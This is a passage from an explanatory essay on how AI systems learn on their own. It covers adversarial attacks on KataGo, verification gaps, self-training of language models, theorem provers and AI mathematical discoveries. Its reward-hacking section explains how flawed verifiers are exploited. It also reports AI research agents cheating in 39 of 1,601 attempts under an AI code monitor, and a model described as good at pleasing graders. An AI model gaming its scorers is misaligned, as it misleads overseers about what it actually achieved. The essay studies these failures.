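In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only against its latest version may never improve, even though each new version beats the one before. If it mostly plays rock, it learns to play paper, then scissors, and then rock again.

One remedy is to train against a mixture of all past versions. After a full cycle, those opponents play rock, paper and scissors about equally often, so no single choice beats them. In idealised forms, this training provably approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training only approximates those forms. KataGo learns from many past games, but that doesn't help with a style of play that never appeared in them.

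Some researchers had argued that circles of this kind matter less in games like Go as players get stronger. The attack on KataGo is a clear exception, since amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, reduced this problem by training a league of players with different strategies, including some that specialised in finding flaws in the others. More varied opponents make a program less likely to forget an old defence or overlook a strange attack, but they require more computation. The league did not solve the problem completely. KataGo's developers compare the blind spots of Go programs to failures that kept AlphaStar from becoming clearly superhuman.

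### Whether targeted training repairs the gaps

KataGo improved on the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem after a week of training on it. In December 2022, its developers also began training it on ring positions to try to remove the cyclic weakness. They started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched just 32 visits per move.

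The researchers then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the contest with later KataGo networks and tried two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

In one defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn to judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer on games it played against itself until it played at about the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits per move.

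The results depend on how much KataGo searches, so the table gives the number of visits for each:

| Go program | Attacker | KataGo's or transformer's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
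| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

One attack on the December 2023 network exploited a different mistake and did not use a ring. KataGo gave up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network had an input that marked the illegal move.

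Targeted training works against a fixed attack. In each of the nine rounds, the new version of KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, using 256 visits per move. It also kept its defences against earlier attackers, because its training data still included games from all previous rounds. The attackers kept finding new versions of the ring rather than returning to old ones, changing its size, its position or the arrangement of stones inside it. To people, these differences are subtle and make the ring no harder to defend. KataGo had learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general pattern.

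The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits using less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the defended KataGo, but at 4,096 visits it won only 4% and stopped improving. The final attacker from the nine rounds did better at high visits, but it used 26% as much compute as its target. Search helps the defended network more than it helped the original, perhaps because a network that recognises some rings gives the search better forecasts.

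The transformer result suggests that the type of network is not the main cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better. The original attacker, trained only on convolutional networks, still won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, because always facing a copy of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strategies that both sides undervalue. The KataGo volunteers' move to transformers in 2026 is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect the weakness to disappear.

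Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust Go program. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. The researchers propose looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, or training a population of players that might discover strategies like the ring on their own.

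## How a system can judge its own work

KataGo kept its blind spots even though the rules of Go score every finished game correctly. Most work outside games has no rules that score the result, so a system that learns from it without people needs another source of scores, and the obvious one is its own judgment.

### The verification gap

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who doubts that AI abilities will jump suddenly, proposed a general condition for autonomous learning. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes him as saying that there has to be "a generator-discriminator gap in the domain in question". This gap, also called the verification gap, means that the system is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. The system can then produce many outputs, score them and train on the best. A verifier is anything that does the scoring, such as the rules of a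 game, a proof checker, a set of program tests or another AI model.

AlphaZero easily meets the condition because of the rules of the game and its search. Human mathematicians also meet it, because following a proof is easier than finding one.

Byrnes accepts the condition but thinks it leaves out what is special about human judgment, which he calls discernment. People can tell whether an idea is coherent in any field, even one where nobody knows the right answers. This ability improves with use. Someone who thinks about mathematics for years gets better at recognising which ideas are plausible and important, even if no proof checker ever corrects them. If judgment keeps improving, the gap between it and the quality of the work need not close as the work improves. Pope had allowed that a system's judgment might improve as its outputs did, but Byrnes gives this far more weight.

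Byrnes gives the example of Alexander Grothendieck, who felt slow and clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas easily, but who went on to rebuild the foundations of a large part of modern mathematics. According to Byrnes, who draws on a mathematician's blog posts, Grothendieck's great strength was knowing when he had found the right way to think about something.

AlphaZero also learns to judge its positions better, by forecasting the result of the game, but the actual results of finished games constantly correct its forecasts. A system that relies only on its own judgment has no comparable source of correction.

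### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes divides progress into three ingredients. Generation produces variations, selection keeps the ones that work better, and open-ended accumulation builds new variations on earlier successes, with no fixed end point. In science, people propose ideas, their colleagues reject most of them, and students learn the rest from textbooks and build on them. AlphaZero has versions of all three, although its accumulation has to end at perfect play.

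Byrnes offers the scheme in reply to Pope's explanation of why humans pulled so far ahead of other animals. Pope emphasises that people pass on ideas at a much higher rate than any other species. He expects no similar leap from AI because language models can already do this. For Byrnes, passing on ideas covers only the first ingredient. A system that generates without selecting needs people to throw out the nonsense. As an example, he cites the misleading AI-generated images that had begun to fill search results.

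He does not deny that language models can judge ideas. A model working through a programming problem often corrects its first guess about which part of the program caused an error. But when he wrote in 2025, publicly available models lacked selection that accumulates. A person who sees that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and scientists in a healthy field remove refuted ideas from their textbooks. A model's correction lasted only while it stayed in the context window, unless people trained the model again.

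Selection can rely on experiment (new evidence from outside) or on internal judgment of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what is already known. Evolution by natural selection uses only experiment, which works only because evolution can go through an extraordinary number of failures. Mathematics without proof checkers uses only internal judgment, and most human research mixes the two. Pope suggested that very fast AI progress might come from systems that gather new data much faster than human scientists do. Byrnes thinks it is a serious mistake to measure an AI's knowledge by the data it has collected, because it takes judgment to decide which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. Some scientists have made far more progress per measurement than others in the same field, and Byrnes says that in his own neuroscience research the data he needs often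 already exists in badly analysed papers.

Byrnes also considers a cynical objection. Moral philosophy, economics, military strategy and law lack ground truth, an independent way to establish the right answer, and the cynic claims they have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. The cynic attributes any progress that does occur to real-world failures, as when armies abandon old strategies after catastrophic defeats or badly run companies go bankrupt. If the cynic is right, human judgment achieves little without experiment, and an AI with the same kind of judgment would achieve little too.

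Byrnes finds some truth in this but thinks it is much too strong. He also thinks it is largely beside the point, because an AI with all three ingredients would be a big change whether it selected ideas by experiment, judgment or both. That answer supports his claim about AI in general, but it is a weaker defence of judgment in the fields the cynic lists, since he does not try to show that moral philosophy has advanced. Mathematics is his best case, but an unusually favourable one, because mathematicians can break an argument into steps small enough for others to check.

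### What an imperfect verifier lets through

A good verifier can greatly increase the share of problems a model solves. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each try, and the tries are independent. Eight tries all fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so with a perfect verifier the model can solve about 83% of such problems by trying eight times and keeping an answer that passes. With enough tries, it would solve nearly all of them.

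Now suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 tries, it accepts all 20 right answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 71% of the accepted answers are right. If the model submits its first accepted answer from up to eight tries, it solves 66% of the problems instead of 83%, and more tries can't raise that above 71%.

On a harder problem, where only 1% of tries succeed, the same verifier is almost useless. Out of 1,000 tries, it accepts 10 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so only 9% of what it accepts is right. The general formula is:

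share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) · e)

Here p is the chance that a try succeeds and e is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. For 71% of accepted answers to be correct again on the harder problem, the verifier could accept only 0.4% of wrong answers, about 1/25 of the earlier rate. A system learning tasks it can hardly do yet therefore needs a much better verifier than one improving skills it already has.

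### From wrong answers to reward hacking

Training on the accepted answers makes the model more likely to produce answers like them. The effect depends on whether the verifier's mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

If they are random, every wrong answer has a fresh 10% chance of passing, whatever it contains. No particular error gains an advantage, while right answers always pass, so the ratio of right answers to wrong ones rises tenfold each round. If they follow a pattern, the same kinds of wrong answer pass every time. A set of program tests might never try an empty input, or an AI grader might like a confident tone. For the harder problem, and a model that copies the accepted answers exactly, the two cases compare as follows:

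| | Right answers, random mistakes | Right answers, patterned mistakes | Answers accepted, patterned mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| After round 1 | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| After round 2 | 50% | 9% | 100% |
| After round 3 | 91% | 9% | 100% |

In the patterned case, the model's score rises to 100% even though 91% of its answers are wrong. Further training then changes nothing, because the verifier passes every answer and no longer favors some over others. This is reward hacking: scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. It can happen without the model intending it, because training reinforces whatever passes.

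The results get worse if the verifier also rejects some right answers. On the easier problem, 71% of the accepted answers were right. If the verifier rejects a tenth of the right answers in each round but none of the flawed ones, the share of flawed answers rises slightly every round, and after nine rounds they are the majority.

A recent example may be GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as highly intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted, and very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's impression of the finished model, and it does not establish what in its training caused these traits.

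### Language models that check their own answers

An early test of self-training without an answer key used majority vote as a simple verifier. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had a Google model with 540 billion weights write 32 worked solutions to each of a set of school mathematics questions. They kept every solution that reached the most common answer to its question and trained the model on those.

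One question asked for the cost of a restaurant meal with a $10 appetizer, four $20 entrees and a 20% tip. Two of the three solutions shown in the paper reach $108. The third leaves out the appetizer and reaches $96, so the majority vote rejects it. The method works because correct solutions tend to agree with each other more often than incorrect ones do. When most of the model's solutions agreed, the answer was usually right, and wrong answers that won the vote tended to win with fewer votes.

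Before this training, the model scored 56.5% on the test questions with a single solution and 74.4% with a vote among several. Afterwards it scored 82.1% with a vote, and a single solution did about as well as the vote had before. Training had built the benefit of the vote into the model's weights, much as AlphaZero's training builds the benefit of search into its network. People still supplied the questions and a few worked examples.

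Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned Pope's condition into a quantity that one can measure:

gap = average score of the answers the verifier keeps − average score of all the answers

In the 20% example, the gap is 71 − 20 = 51 percentage points. A model that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one point, so the relative gap divides the gap by the room left for improvement. In the 20% example, that is 51/80, or 64%. A model trained on the kept answers improves by at least the gap minus any error in copying them. Anthony, Tian and Barber had earlier named both the gap and the copying error for expert iteration, where search takes the place of the verifier.

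Song and colleagues measured the gap in models of many sizes from three families. They sampled 128 answers to each question from each model and had the same model judge them. The model either labeled each answer correct or incorrect, scored it from 1 to 10 with reasons, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing under almost every method, even though they got some questions right. For larger models, the relative gap under the more reliable methods grew steadily with the compute used in the model's original training. When one model judged another's answers, the gap rose with the judge's ability and fell with the other model's ability, because a better model's errors are harder to spot. Judging was also lenient, with 10 out of 10 the most common score for every model. Combining methods increased the gap. For a model with 1.5 billion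 weights, the gap was 5.3 points with one check, 2.8 with another, and 7.7 when only answers that passed both were kept.

Some tasks had no gap to exploit. On trivia questions, a model with 72 billion weights answered 41% correctly, and filtering by its own verdicts changed that by less than a point. A model needs the same knowledge to check a trivia answer as to produce one. Most of the models also gained nothing on small sudoku puzzles, which is more surprising because checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in. The 72-billion-weight model was an exception, and filtering raised its share of correct grids from 9% to 26%. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in their training text but few checked sudoku grids, so they may not have learned how to check one.

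### Why the gains run out

Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle on models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer in larger models. In earlier experiments, self-rewarding models, which train on the scores they give their own answers, had also levelled off quickly. Some of the apparent gain in the first round came from the models learning to write answers in the format the test expected.

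The updated model did the judging in each round, so its judgment could improve in the way Byrnes describes, but it did not improve fast enough to keep the gap open. This is evidence against the idea that better judgment comes automatically from better answers, though nobody trained the models to judge, and all of them were much weaker than the models of 2026.

The models' answers also became less varied. Training made the models more likely to produce a right answer within one or a few tries per question, but less likely to produce one within many tries. Song and colleagues suggest that a model often fails to recognise a right answer that it rarely produces, so training removes that answer and settles on a common wrong one. The knockout tournaments had a similar weakness. Each round added less than the one before, because more and more of the surviving answers exploited the judge's mistakes.

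Training a model on its own outputs without any selection can make it worse, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time and its successor learns from 100 samples. There is a 37% chance that none of the samples contains that answer, and in that case later generations have nothing to learn it from. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reliable verifier prevented this decline.

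There is also a theoretical argument that self-training has a ceiling. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model cannot create information about the world by processing its own outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that self-training still helps because it makes the model better at using knowledge it already has.

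A language model writes one word at a time, and the most probable next word may not lead to the most probable complete answer. Suppose the model gives word A a probability of 0.6 and word B 0.4. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.2. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. A model that always picks the most probable next word starts with A and misses the most probable answer. Scoring a complete answer is easy, but finding the best one can require searching an enormous number of them. Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training a model toward the answers it rates highest.

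The researchers tested this by drawing 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often beat picking the most likely word at each step, and training some of the models on the selected answers preserved the improvement. They also proved that methods that simply copy the selected answers work only if the original model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can partly avoid this requirement.

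Sharpening ends once a model always gives the answer that it originally rated highest. The model then has nothing more to gain from that rating, even on questions where the rating was wrong. The inequality alone allows more improvement than this. The rules of chess determine perfect play, so AlphaZero needed only a great deal of computation to work out what the rules imply, and no new facts about chess. Likewise, the axioms of mathematics determine which proofs are valid. But no amount of computation on a model's own outputs can determine the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

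### With a score and without one

Two studies from August 2026, both from Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers, compare what AI can do with and without an outside score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. The agents' own weights did not change, so this was AI-driven research and not autonomous learning, but success in both depends on a verifier that is hard to fool.

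Chen and colleagues based each score on three to five public tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The agents never saw the test questions, and another AI model read their code and blocked forbidden shortcuts. A separate hidden test measured whether the gains carried over. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden test. When the agents worked toward only one public test, the gains did not carry over.

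The agents still tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, they copied the format of the tests or disguised a banned plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its problem.

The check that training had not damaged the models' other abilities had a less obvious weakness. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them. Every method passed because each fall was within the margin of error, but together the falls suggest a real decline that the check was too imprecise to detect.

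The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on the seven problems where the researchers had proposed ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge work without an outside score to rely on. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model had to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. They estimate that other researchers would match these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, managed 60%, and nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

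Baig and colleagues found that thinking for longer raised Fable 5's result from 48% to 60%. Many models were sensitive to the order of the two proposals. They also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, although the models' instructions warned against this. Removing the question improved the models' results by 17 points on pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

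Taken alone, the 77% makes the human results look more reassuring than they are. When the researchers first scored proposals on their own, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after Baig and colleagues had them discuss the proposals in pairs and kept only the judgments they felt strongly about. It rose further for pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. The same model wrote all the proposals, so many may have been about equally good. Still, the discernment that Byrnes describes was hard to detect until the researchers had discussed the proposals and the less certain judgments had been dropped.

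A reader in the forum discussion of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers, who spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model, which used little text and no web search. Experts can also share a mistake, so a model that agrees with them may still be wrong. *TastyBench*, another early attempt to measure research judgment, avoided expert opinion by asking models which papers would gain citations fastest. Models near the frontier did badly at this too, but its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of quality.

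Weak judgment may have mattered little to Chen and colleagues' agents because an agent that can test a new method every half hour does not need to start with a good one. Results were about the same in the 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea and the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to appear only when an AI has been working for days, so that each method would take a long run to test. An agent would then have far fewer attempts, and choosing which methods to try would depend much more on the kind of judgment that Baig and colleagues measured.

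## Mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score an answer, as it can score a chess game by applying the rules. It can check a proof line by line if the proof is in a formal language, and it can run a program and measure the result. A system could therefore practise on problems for as long as it has computing power, much as AlphaZero practised on games.

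### Lean in place of the rules

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, earlier results or the theorem's assumptions.

In Lean, a proof that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even starts with the goal of finding a number c such that a + b = c + c. The first step unpacks the assumptions, giving a = k + k and b = m + m for some k and m. The second step sets c to k + m, which leaves the goal k + k + m + m = (k + m) + (k + m). The third step proves this equation with a built-in routine for simple algebra, and the proof is complete because no goals remain.

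A step corresponds to a move, and the remaining goals correspond to the position on the board. Lean computes the new goals after each step and rejects any step that breaks its rules, so a finished proof is as certain a result as checkmate. A step can be legal but bad. For example, choosing k as the value of c is allowed, but it leaves the goal k + k + m + m = k + k, which is false unless m is zero. A program can undo such a step and try another, as AlphaZero does in its search.

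A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a proof step can contain any formula, so the network has to write the step instead of picking it from a list. Language models can do this. A harder problem is that a prover, unlike AlphaZero, has no opponent at its own level. If a theorem is far too hard for the prover, the search ends without a proof, which doesn't show whether the theorem is false or which steps were good. The prover therefore needs a source of problems of the right difficulty.

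### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Few people write mathematics in the formal language Lean, so DeepMind trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), this produced 80 million formal problems, about 80 for each original.

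Mistakes in translation do limited harm because a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise, though its solution doesn't answer the original question. If the translator leaves out the condition that a number is positive, for example, the problem changes and the new statement may be false. But AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean checks the proof or disproof against the translated statement.

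AlphaProof's language model suggests steps, and a tree search explores where they lead. Each proof or disproof that Lean accepts becomes training material for the model, which can then solve harder problems. This is expert iteration with Lean as the scorer. AlphaProof trained this way on millions of problems for weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

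DeepMind translated the six contest problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others.

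AlphaProof spent part of that time training. For a hard problem, it generated variations, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the original. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2024) relays examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. AlphaProof might try to prove a statement only for even numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. The variations are easier, so some attempts succeed and give the network proofs to learn from.

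This resembles KataGo's week on a single Go problem, except that AlphaProof wrote all its own variations. For those few days, it learned without new data or guidance from people. However, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes this training as starting from the general model, so what the network learned from one contest problem may not have helped with the next.

Search alone takes much less computation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of problems for testing provers, ran a slightly updated AlphaProof without the training on variations. The network has 3 billion weights, which is small for a language model. An attempt with 1,000 simulations took about three minutes on one of Google's AI chips, and one with 16,000 took about 48 minutes.

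### A prover that sets its own exercises

AlphaProof's general training depended on the million problems that people had written. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, tried to reduce this dependence with a language model that proposes new statements as the conjecturer and tries to prove them as the prover. Their motivation was that earlier provers trained by expert iteration on a fixed set of problems had soon stopped improving, because they found too few correct proofs of the remaining problems.

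STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) has a conjecturer that writes statements and a prover that tries to prove them. Suppose the prover tries three conjectures 32 times each, and proves the first every time, the second twice, and the third never. STP trains the conjecturer on statements like the second, which the prover can only just prove, because the prover has little left to learn from the first and has no proof of the third to learn from. As the prover improves, those statements become too easy, and the conjecturer has to learn to write harder ones. *Bourbaki* (2025), a paper on another prover, explains that STP's prover also keeps working on the original theorems.

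During training in Lean, STP generated 51.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection, compared with the previous best of 13.1%, from expert iteration. The 13.1% came from earlier work, so other differences between the systems may explain part of the gain. STP was still weak on harder mathematics. With up to 3,200 attempts per problem, it proved 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam, a contest for university students in North America.

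Newer provers are far stronger. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two agents, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. AxiomProver also proved open research conjectures, including one about numerical semigroups (sets of whole numbers closed under addition).

STP's conjecturer partly replaces an opponent at the right level, but it is less reliable. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics even when the starting statements are varied, and that training can become unstable as the mix of problems shifts. Researchers have proved that some forms of self-play converge in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that those results do not cover a conjecturer and a prover,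 because the two cooperate.

### True but worthless

Every game of chess AlphaZero plays is practice at the task it is supposed to learn, but proving a random true statement often teaches nothing useful. Lean will accept a proof that 48,213 + 9,977 = 58,190, and a program could produce such theorems forever without learning any mathematics worth knowing. Choosing harder statements does not solve this, because a program that proposes statements can make them harder by adding irrelevant conditions or combining unrelated facts.

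Lean can verify that a statement is true, but not that it is worth proving. AlphaProof didn't have to make that judgment because people had already chosen its problems as worth solving. Researchers have been working on programs that generate conjectures since the 1980s, and *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) cites two such efforts from 1987 and 1988. Byrnes's "discernment" includes the ability to recognise which ideas matter, which a proof checker doesn't provide.

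### Programs that search for better programs

For programs, the verifier is often a computer that runs the code and measures how well it works. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system built on this idea. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate program. The system shows some of its best programs so far to language models, which propose changes. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the system stores the good ones for later rounds. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the fast Gemini Flash model provides a wide range of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro provides better ones.

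The Gemini models' weights do not change during this loop. The models propose better changes over time because the stored programs they start from improve. If someone deleted the store, the system would have to begin again. AlphaEvolve therefore accumulates successes, but it does not learn autonomously in the strict sense. For that, DeepMind would have to train the models on the changes that worked.

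The programs it finds can still speed up the training of later models. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made one important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that this code took up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

Google DeepMind has also applied this kind of search to proofs, with a system called AlphaProof Nexus. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of how many conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences AI can settle, describes the system. It keeps a shared collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files with some parts still unproved. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro revise the sketches using Lean's error messages, and can pass a single unproved part to AlphaProof. The system saves AlphaProof's answers so that agents don't send it the same part twice, and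 stops when a sketch has no unproved parts left. AlphaProof was trained earlier, but progress on a given conjecture is stored in the sketches and saved answers.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth or can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, settled the question by showing that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can break down in a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up.

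OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems, its researchers assigned groups of agents using this model to all the open ones. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

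The researchers had also given the agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, showing that such a fluid can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. Later, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

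The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading released model at the time. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's executives as putting the cost in the "millions of dollars".

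Lean had a different role here than in AlphaProof. After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The agents could run code, so they may have used Lean or other checks along the way, but much of the work was deciding which of many unfinished ideas deserved more effort, which a proof checker can't do. People and Codex made some of those decisions, so the result is only partly evidence of the agents' own judgment.

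It is also unclear how much the agents relied on recent human work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problems. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but OpenAI's solution to the full problem did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its public release. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If it did, the model had learned from new human mathematics as well as from its own practice.

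### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A second major result, in October 2026, took far less computation. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition lists up to three variables with a value for each, and at least one of those variables must have its listed value. Trying all the combinations takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work.

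Much faster methods than this existed, but their exponents all still grew in proportion to n. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this was unavoidable. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Such a change can make a large difference. With 100 variables, for example, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, while 2 to the power √n is 1,024. This example is invented and does not show the speed of Anthropic's algorithm. The algorithm also counts how many combinations satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem. Moon's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models independently refuted the hypothesis.

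An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million tokens. OpenAI's 10,000 agents used more than 9,000 times as many on Navier–Stokes, so each agent used, on average, about as many as the Claude model did. Anthropic does not report how many attempts failed, if any, so the total number of tokens used to find the algorithm may have been higher.

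The hypothesis concerns every possible input, however large, so running the algorithm on examples could not have refuted it. Refuting it takes a proof, and Anthropic's is written in Lean, whose checker can establish that a theorem is true before any person understands why. The paper's entry on Hexagon, the website that hosts it, describes the text as mainly AI-generated and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's own October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

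### How much of this was learning

Byrnes wrote in an early 2025 essay that AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, but this was out of date within about a year and a half. In May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), one of its models disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Results on Navier–Stokes and the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed, and in October OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence that AI can do this on its own than Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because OpenAI's staff redirected the agents during the Navier–Stokes search.

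These results show that AI can make major discoveries in mathematics, but not that it learned to do so the way AlphaZero learned chess. OpenAI credits a large improvement in its internal model, which was still getting better as training continued. During the search, the researchers moved the agents to a version that had been trained further. This looks like autonomous learning, but OpenAI has not disclosed what the model was training on, whether it started from an earlier model, or how much of the material came from people. Anthropic's paper gives no information about how its model was trained.

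OpenAI also does not say that it trained the model during those 88 hours on the agents' work. In its account, the agents shared their progress as text, through messages, the Euler solution and the ideas that Codex collected. This resembles AlphaEvolve's store of programs more than AlphaProof's training on variations. Later models can still read the finished proof or train on it.

A laboratory could separate the two contributions by giving the same problem and the same number of agents to several versions of one model, saved at different points in a training run that used no new human data. If the later versions solved more, the model would have been learning autonomously. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported such a comparison with these results.

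## Whether language models keep improving with more reinforcement learning

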